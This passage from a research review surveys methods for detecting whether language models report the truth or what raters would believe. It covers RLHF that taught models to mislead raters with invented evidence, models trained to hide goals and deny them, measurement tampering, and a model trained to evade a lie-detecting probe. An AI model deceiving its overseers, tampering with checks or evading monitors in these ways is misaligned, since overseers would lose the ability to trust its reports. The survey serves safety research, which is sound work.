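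The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approved. To compare the two versions fairly, Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that both got wrong.

| Task and training score | Change in approval of all answers, in points | False positives before | False positives after | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 |
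| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and wrote less readable programs that passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, people approved the models' wrong answers far less often.

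However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), concluded from the code that major bugs may account for much of that paper's result. During training on the reading task, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, which usually removed the part that contained the answer. The scoring models received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, their models each settled on one option, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

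Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, the one that used general chatbot preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the scorer, used a model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy along with the score, so they found no support for the original claim. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy fell considerably, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy didn't return. The new model or the added reasoning may therefore explain part of the difference. They used no human raters and didn't rerun the other two experiments. The original researchers replied that shortened texts are common in such training, and that hurried people can't check a long passage either.

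The raters approved more wrong answers after training. The review doesn't change that measurement, but it makes the reading results weak evidence about what ordinary training produces. They are even weaker evidence of a human simulator, because a model that has never seen the relevant page has no better answer to withhold. The review weakens the programming result less. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but the reviewers said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They also accept the general argument that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

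### Small models in place of human labellers

Experiments with human raters are slow, so many researchers use a small model as the labeller. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual design. They train a small *teacher* on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a larger *student* on the teacher's labels. They also train a copy of the student on correct labels, to find out how well it can do. This last score, the ceiling, is useful evidence of what the student could have answered. The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

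(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the student recovered almost nothing with the smallest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when the teacher was closer to it in size. On predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, it usually recovered about 10%. The correct labels in the preference task are human judgments, so the low figure there reflects a failure to learn what people like rather than a failure to report facts.

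Mixing the student's own predictions into the labels improved the results on language questions. Suppose the teacher gives a 20% chance that an answer is correct, while the student puts the chance above 50%. The method rounds the student's prediction up to 100% and gives it a weight that reaches 75% for the largest students. At that weight, the student trains towards 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100%, or 80%. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were similar in size.

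A student can recover a large share of the gap while copying many errors. In the example of 500 questions, the labeller is right on 80%. If the ceiling is 92%, Models A and B each recover a third of the gap. Model A differs from the labeller on 20 questions and is right on all of them. Model B differs on 140, correcting 80 mistakes and making 60 new ones.

Theorists have used such disagreement to explain the student's gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives their result in the form

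student's error ≤ teacher's error − (disagreement − ε),

where disagreement improves the student except for a remainder ε. If we simply count right and wrong yes-or-no answers, ε has to be at least twice the share of questions on which the student introduces a new mistake. It is 24% for Model B and zero for Model A. Model A therefore looks ideal by this measure, although it copies most of the labeller's errors.

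Burns and colleagues also found that, without the confidence method, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some errors. In many cases a student improved early in training and then got worse as it learned more of the teacher's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but choosing that moment requires the correct labels.

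Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues note that future models may imitate people much more easily than these students imitated their teacher, because large language models learn to predict human writing, not a smaller model's mistakes. They connect this directly with the human simulator. The students had also probably seen material like the test questions during their earlier training, which made the right answers easier to elicit. As a partial check, the researchers used image models that had never trained on labels. A teacher with 56.6% accuracy produced a student with 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%.

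### Errors that follow a pattern

Later work has tried to find out which errors students copy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explains how a student that is right 60% of the time could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, if the two models are right on different questions. Out of 100 questions, both might answer 45 correctly, only the teacher 25 and only the student 15. A student that learned 20 of the teacher's 25 and kept 10 of its own 15 would get 75 right.

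According to the mathematical analysis in *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. A less accurate teacher can therefore be better if the student can't easily reproduce its mistakes. Harris and colleagues, who proposed describing the evaluator during training, similarly conjecture that a model corrects faulty feedback when the intended behaviour is the simplest fit to the data. If human labellers make the kind of mistakes that language models represent well, the student may learn those mistakes too. Researchers still disagree about why students improve on their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger penalties in training and early stopping among the existing explanations, and seeks one that requires none of them.

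*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that, in its model, a student trained on systematically biased labels doesn't converge on the right answers however many labels it gets.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied weak teachers that rely on misleading cues. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a teacher may judge the animal partly by the background. Suppose the background is unusual in 5% of the photographs the teacher learned from, but in 40% of those it labels for the student. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the student always beats its teacher, given enough labels, when these two percentages are equal. When they differ, the student may fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink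 as the difference grows. Experiments on real images agreed with the theory. Retraining the student on the examples about which it was most confident helped consistently when the percentages were far apart. This relies on the student being right where it is confident, so it wouldn't help a student that has fully absorbed the teacher's mistake.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on clear photographs, then had it label photographs distorted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 distortions, the student ended up worse than its teacher. A human expert might have similar trouble with scans from an unfamiliar machine.

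Jeon and colleagues address this by using several teachers. The student first learns from examples on which all the teachers agree, then gradually learns how much weight to give each one. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one was best, and it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar material. The method needs teachers that make different mistakes, because the student begins by learning any mistake they all share.

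A newer method tries to discard bad labels before training the student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal state whether each label was correct. They then trained the student only on the labels rated most likely to be correct. In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the teacher was right 52.6% of the time.

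| What the student trained on | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 79.4% |
| Teacher's labels for randomly chosen questions | 86.0% |
| Teacher's most trusted labels | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

The student was already much better than its teacher before training, so comparing the two after training is not very informative. More strikingly, labels from such a poor teacher still improved the student, and filtering made them as useful as correct labels. Across eight teacher-student pairs, the filtered labels were statistically indistinguishable from correct labels in five, better in one and worse in two.

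It is unclear how well this would work with human labellers. The network needs correct labels for similar questions, and it became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also takes the teacher's internal state as input, which is available for a small model but not for a person. A developer would have to use something like the labeller's stated confidence or response time instead, but a labeller deceived by a good fake may answer quickly and confidently.

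### Honesty training on unrelated questions

A developer can also leave the labels as they are, train a model to be honest on easy subjects, and test whether it becomes honest on others. *New paper shows truthfulness and instruction following don't generalize by default* reports that, in an early test, models trained to judge how well answers follow ordinary instructions, such as a request for a healthy grocery list, did poorly on common misconceptions and favoured answers that resembled internet text. Common misconceptions are useful for testing whether a model reports the truth or what a human would conclude, because many people get them wrong and the tester knows the truth.

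More recent experiments had better results on a different problem, models that conceal something they know. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. The experiments used five situations in which versions of Anthropic's Claude often lied. In one, the model answered a multiple-choice question correctly when asked neutrally, but incorrectly when the user seemed to want the information for a harmful purpose. The correct neutral answer is evidence that the model knew the truth. Another situation came from MASK, a test that works similarly. Anthropic explains that testers first ask for the model's belief in a neutral setting, then put it under pressure, for instance by having it represent someone whose reputation is at stake, and check whether it contradicts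 itself.

Wang and colleagues didn't allow any training on labels from the five situations. Their best method used unrelated subjects to train the model to answer honestly when users encouraged it to deceive. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding instructions to be honest raised it to 65%. Part of the increase may have been easier to achieve than it looks. The researchers had chosen the harmful-purpose questions because the model answered every one of them falsely, so even making its answers random would have raised its score there.

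One of their situations resembles the vault. They trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple code and to deny doing so. Someone who can't read the code can't tell whether the denial is true, but the model also obeys new coded instructions, which shows that it understands them. Simulating that person's beliefs would not lead the model to admit that it follows the instructions.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, taught GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They wrote 385 factual school questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. They tested it on long tasks in which instructions gave it a hidden goal, such as booking flights with only one expensive airline or obtaining a user's email address, and told it not to reveal the goal. Before training,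 the model always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted having one, and when it had none, it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. A combined measure of missed and false admissions, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0 to 0.98. The model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, but it pursued the goal as successfully as before.

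The low rate of false confessions matters because a model that had merely learned to confess would also have confessed when it had no hidden goal. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* illustrates why training experiments need such comparisons. It describes training models to judge a writer's sex, using either true or false labels, then testing them on unrelated subjects, including topics the Chinese government censors. The training changed the models' answers on censored topics by the same amount whether the labels were true or false. If the researchers had used only true labels, they might have wrongly attributed the change to honesty.

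Concealing a known secret also differs from answering a question that no human can check. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the secret was an English sentence that the researchers had written into the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat it. In the SmartVault, the model must be willing to answer honestly and must also translate what it knows into words. A human simulator isn't deliberately hiding anything, so training it to admit mistakes might teach it to admit only the ones a person would recognise.

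### Questions that no tester can answer

Every experiment here needed a tester who knew more than the labeller, such as a reader without a time limit, a bilingual speaker or whoever wrote the secret instructions. Passing shows that a model isn't simulating that particular labeller, but it could still be simulating the tester. Model B's 80 right answers are consistent with that too.

A tester can make this explanation less plausible by widening the gap in knowledge between the people who label the training data and those who supply the test answers. The tester might train the model on verdicts that people reached in three minutes, then test it against the verdicts of people who had an hour, specialists who had a week, and teams with better instruments. If its accuracy falls at each step, the developer should expect it to fall further on questions that the best team can't answer. If it stays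 at 80%, that is some reason for confidence, but the next step may not resemble the earlier ones. Christiano's proposal has a similar sequence, from questions that people answer quickly to questions that careful people get wrong until a very thorough analysis corrects them. His last category is questions that humans never get right, where he lists the model's accuracy as a question mark.

New knowledge can move a question out of that category. Suppose every referee accepts a proof with a subtle sign error, and a mathematician finds the error a year later. The proof then becomes a good conflict question for any model that hasn't read about the discovery. Before the discovery, a tester using the proof would have marked the honest answer wrong.

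## Reading the model's own estimate from its activations

Even when nobody can answer a question, a developer can examine the computation that produced the model's answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer passes on a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the model's *activations*. A model that outputs "safe" may have computed at some middle layer that the diamond is gone, then computed what a labeller would say. Training rewards only the final output, so someone who distrusts that output has reason to examine earlier layers.

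### How a probe works

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

*p* = σ(θ · φ + *b*),

where φ is the list of activations, θ is a list of weights (one for each activation), *b* is a constant, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With three activations of 0.5, −1 and 2, weights of 1, 0.5 and 1.5, and *b* = −1, the sum is 2 and *p* is about 0.88. To train the probe, developers run the model on labelled statements, record the activations at one layer, and adjust θ and *b* until *p* is high for statements labelled true and low for the others. The model itself doesn't change. The weights define a *direction*, and *p* rises as the activations move along it.

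A probe this simple can only read what the model has already computed. That gives it an advantage over an answerer that could learn to simulate a labeller from scratch. But the model may already have computed what people would say. Suppose one direction in the predictor's activations tracks "the diamond is on the pedestal" and another tracks "a viewer will think the diamond is on the pedestal". A probe trained on human labels could learn either direction, and predictable mistakes in the labels would favour the second, just as they favour a human simulator.

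Language models seem to keep track of more than one point of view. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on two 7-billion-parameter models and could read from the same model both the beliefs of a story's protagonist and those of an onlooker called the "oracle".

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers in some contexts, to test whether a probe would follow the model's output or the truth. They trained each of eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained Bob. Under one such rule, a sum counts as correct only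 if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one.

The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. Because the model answers correctly for Alice, a probe can succeed in training by reading either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to output. The two differ on Bob's prompts.

The probes mostly tracked the correct answer at middle layers but sometimes followed the model's output at later ones. Mallen and colleagues therefore needed to choose a layer without using correct answers for Bob's prompts. They took the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over guessing on Alice's prompts reached 95% of its maximum. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.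 The best probe ranked a random true item above a random false one 79% of the time, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 53% to the ceiling of 87%.

The ground truth here is unusually good because arithmetic and geography settle many of the questions, and the model's answers for Alice show that it has the information. But Bob's rule contradicts many of Alice's labels, so a direction for "what Bob would say" doesn't fit the probe's training data, whereas a human simulator in the vault would fit every label. The experiment therefore shows that a probe needn't follow the model's output, but not that it would avoid a verdict that agrees with every label. Probes trained on Bob's labels also didn't switch to following the output when the prompt named Alice, so the activations may contain something like Bob's verdict too.

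Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful contexts without extracting an answer. They combined the outputs of probes at every layer and measured how far each pattern was from the patterns for Alice's easy questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5, even though they built the detector without any examples of Bob's behaviour.

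### Searching for consistency instead of using labels

If the labels are the problem, a developer might try to find the right direction without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search*, an earlier relative of the coherence-based labelling that Wen and colleagues later applied to a model's outputs. (It also predates the work on weak teachers by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues.)

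The method turns each question into a pair of statements, *x*⁺ with the answer "yes" and *x*⁻ with the answer "no". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average of each group, which removes most of the difference due to the words "yes" and "no" themselves. It then looks for a probe that minimizes the average of

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

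Across five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after an adjustment for their bias towards one answer, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with examples answered incorrectly, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Minimizing the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

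Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish knowledge from other features. If *p*(*x*⁺) is 1 when a labeller would say "yes" to a question and 0 when she wouldn't, and *p*(*x*⁻) is the opposite, then both terms of the loss are zero for every question. A perfect simulator of the labeller therefore gets the lowest possible loss, and the same is true for any other yes-or-no feature of a question.

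The proof doesn't show which feature a search would find in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, the task was to say whether a film review was positive. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then presented a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't include her answer to the question being tested. Nearly half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave her wrong answer for texts about companies while doing well on other topics.

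Even these probes may not have been reading an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film experiment, the direction might only track whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's sentence.

Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features that resemble truth in this way, so a developer could go through them to find the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The results with quirky models also count against the method. In the hardest test, it recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions but 15% when it used all the questions, even though its main attraction was that it could use unlabelled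 questions. One advantage was that it rarely followed the model's output.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four tests closer to the SmartVault. In *measurement tampering*, an AI makes several measurements show a good outcome that didn't happen. Each test has a *trusted set*, in which all the measurements are correct, and an *untrusted set*, in which some are the result of tampering. The model learns to predict the measurements. The developer then has to separate real successes from fakes among the cases where every measurement looks good, without correct labels for the untrusted set.

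| Question | Measurements | What counted as the truth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in a simulated vault after a short program runs? | Its shine, its hardness and the vault's printed description | Whether the diamond is in the vault's list of contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Will the AI in a story really reach its profit target? | GPT-4's predictions of what three checks by an auditor would show | GPT-4's answer about whether the money is there | The best technique was useful but far from perfect |
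| Does a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | GPT-4's answers to questions about the edited text | GPT-4's answer about the condition | The best technique clearly beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Is a program correct? | Whether it passes the given tests | Reference solutions, some written by GPT-4 | No technique made much progress |

In one of the vault programs, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other lines of code falsify the reported shine and description. All three measurements then indicate a diamond.

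One technique uses failed tampering to detect successful tampering. If some measurements are good and others bad, something has probably interfered with them, so the researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases and applied it where all the measurements agreed. This works only if successful and failed tampering produce similar activations. Another technique removes from the activations the direction that best predicts "all the measurements look good", and then trains a probe on the trusted set. That direction can't separate real successes from fake ones, because both have good measurements, and removing it may force the probe to rely on something else. In the vault example, this would mean removing the direction that predicts whether the camera shows the diamond, then training a probe to detect whether the diamond is there.

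Looking for signs of tampering did best on the stories and the edited texts. Some methods trained only on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, meaning they rated the fakes as more likely to be real than the real successes. Roger and colleagues describe the diamond results inconsistently. In their summary table, four techniques score close to a probe trained on correct labels, but they write in the text that a large difference remained.

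Two of the tests also treat GPT-4's judgment as the truth. A perfect score on the stories would show that a method can separate GPT-4's opinion of what happened from its opinion of what an auditor would find. That distinction is useful, but it is still between two of GPT-4's judgments.

Mallen and colleagues thought their own tests were more like supervising a capable AI than these are, because nobody trains the models in these tests on the truth. But the vault's predictor also learns only from what its sensors show, so these tests resemble the vault in that respect. A failure is harder to interpret without such training, because the model may never have inferred what happened.

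### Models that describe activations in words

A probe answers one fixed question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in words. They insert the activations into the oracle's computation at placeholder tokens, then ask a question such as "Is this statement true?" The training set had about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the other model had received, and some were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest, which needed no human labels, asked the oracle to guess the words just before or after those the activations came from.

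The main tests used models in which researchers had planted secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had trained a model to hint at a word without ever saying it, so the hidden word served as the ground truth. On 20 models of this kind, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and rarely show uncertainty, because nobody trained them to express it.

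An oracle learned to judge whether statements are true from statements that people had already checked, so like any other answerer trained on such labels, it may have learned what people would conclude. Finding the hidden word "gold" shows that the oracle can read something the model doesn't output, but it doesn't show whether the oracle reports the truth or what people would conclude, because the task has no human verdict that differs from the right answer.

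A related shortcut makes oracles hard to test. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) explain that an oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, as anyone who had read the text could. In the vault, such an oracle would reconstruct the faked video and report that the diamond is safe. Their improved oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, but still invented them frequently. One remedy is to ask several times. In the hidden-word test, keeping only the words given in at least eight of ten attempts raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer in just 19.4% of cases. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on narrow tasks, the oracles never did better than simple linear probes.

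Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, don't use labelled questions in their main training. One language model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the quantity they minimize as ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*. The ground truth is the activation itself, so no labeller can mislead the training. The method resembles the contest proposal to reward answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's internal variables.

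It shares a weakness with that proposal, because a description can help rebuild an activation without being true. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions were informative for three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, but made false claims about the text those models had read, at a rate that didn't fall with training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal that a model has hidden knowledge, was misled by a hint, or silently made something up. All the scores improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse.

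### Larger models and the problem of checking beliefs

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Two detectors were linear probes, one used the probabilities the model gave to certain answers, and the fourth was another AI that read the model's written reasoning. In the first set of tests, the researchers told each model to lie about general-knowledge questions that it answered correctly when asked neutrally. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

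The researchers then trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter models to hide something. One version assumed that its user was a woman. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form, but when asked directly about the user's gender, it denied having any information. In its written reasoning, it stated the assumption and decided to deny it. On these models, the two earlier detectors that didn't read the reasoning had balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.50, where guessing gives 0.5. A new probe, trained on the model's replies to a follow-up question about whether it had lied, reached 0.65. The AI that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret, which favoured that detector.

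Cooney and colleagues argue that earlier tests may have had unreliable ground truth. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it or just repeat it by reflex, and in either case it isn't lying. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. A looser standard is common. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. The correct answers show that the model has the information in some context, though perhaps not when it gives the wrong answer.

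Stricter checks require proof that a model believes the opposite of what it says. To get that proof, researchers need another way to detect the belief, so they can test detectors only on lies they can already detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other tools in an audit.

A probe can also score very high by detecting something other than the model's own estimate. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another copy on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the copies' activations almost perfectly. But the training itself leaves a trace that probes can detect nearly as well, regardless of the answers' content. The direction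 associated with wrong answers was partly separate from this trace, but it did little better than chance when the questions were reworded. The ground-truth labels recorded which copy had produced the activations, and Zolfaghari does not claim that the copies trained on wrong answers still represented the right ones.

### Whether such a direction is a belief

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised doubts about the whole approach in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023). According to Farquhar and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that contrast-consistent search sometimes finds features unrelated to truth, and that consistency alone can't guarantee that a feature represents what is true.

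One reply is that a developer can do without the word "belief". Farquhar and colleagues focus on whatever in the model causes it to predict successfully, which developers would like to read. Christiano and colleagues similarly looked for features that improve the AI's predictions. This makes the question easier to test, but an accurate probe isn't enough, because the model also has to use the feature.

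Researchers can test whether the model uses the estimate by changing the activations along the direction and checking whether its behavior changes. When Zolfaghari tried this, changes large enough to have a measurable effect also made the text less fluent, so the result was inconclusive. The translation into French is another kind of evidence, because the model's assumption about the user affected the translation even though nobody had asked about it.

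A readout may also reflect an estimate that the model didn't have earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a model plays a guessing game and is supposed to have a secret concept in mind. When researchers asked about the concept at different points, the readout drifted, and they concluded that the model's belief was changing. But the model may not have settled on a concept, in which case each readout showed only what it favoured at that moment. Similarly, asking about the diamond may cause the predictor to form an estimate that it didn't have when it chose its plan. That estimate could still be the best available answer, but it wouldn't show that an earlier answer was dishonest.

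### When the probe and the answer disagree

A designer can use a probe without first deciding whether it reads the model's beliefs. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers, as long as it makes different mistakes.

In the earlier example, the human simulator called 940 plans safe, of which 40 are hidden thefts. Suppose a probe disagrees with that answer on 30 of the thefts and, by mistake, on 45 of the 900 safe plans. Then 30 of the 75 disputed plans are thefts, or 40%, compared with about 4% of all 940. Of the other 865 plans, 10 are thefts, or a little over 1%. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to investigate a plan or drop it, but the designer shouldn't conclude from it that the AI is lying, since most disputed plans are safe.

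These figures assume that the probe tracks the diamond. If it instead tracks what a viewer would conclude, it will agree with the human simulator on all 40 thefts, and the two will disagree only on the probe's 45 mistakes. Agreement between the probe and the answerer is therefore poor evidence of safety when both learned from the same labels. The designer can stage thefts to estimate how often a probe catches fakes, but can't do this for a kind of fake that nobody knows how to stage.

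A disagreement between the probe and the model's answer is more informative if other evidence supports one of them. The designer can reword the question, try probes from other layers, and ask the model what the scale under the pedestal will show. If the results support the probe, the answer is probably not the model's best estimate. If only one probe disagrees, and only for one wording, the probe is more likely to be wrong.

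The value of a disagreement between the probe and the model's answer also depends on how the developer has used the probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) includes a model trained to evade such a readout, and recommends combining the readout with other checks. Ordinary development could also teach a model to evade the probe, without anyone intending it. If training penalizes answers that conflict with the probe, the model can avoid the penalty by changing its activations and keeping the same answers. Using the probe to choose plans likewise favours the fakes that it misses.
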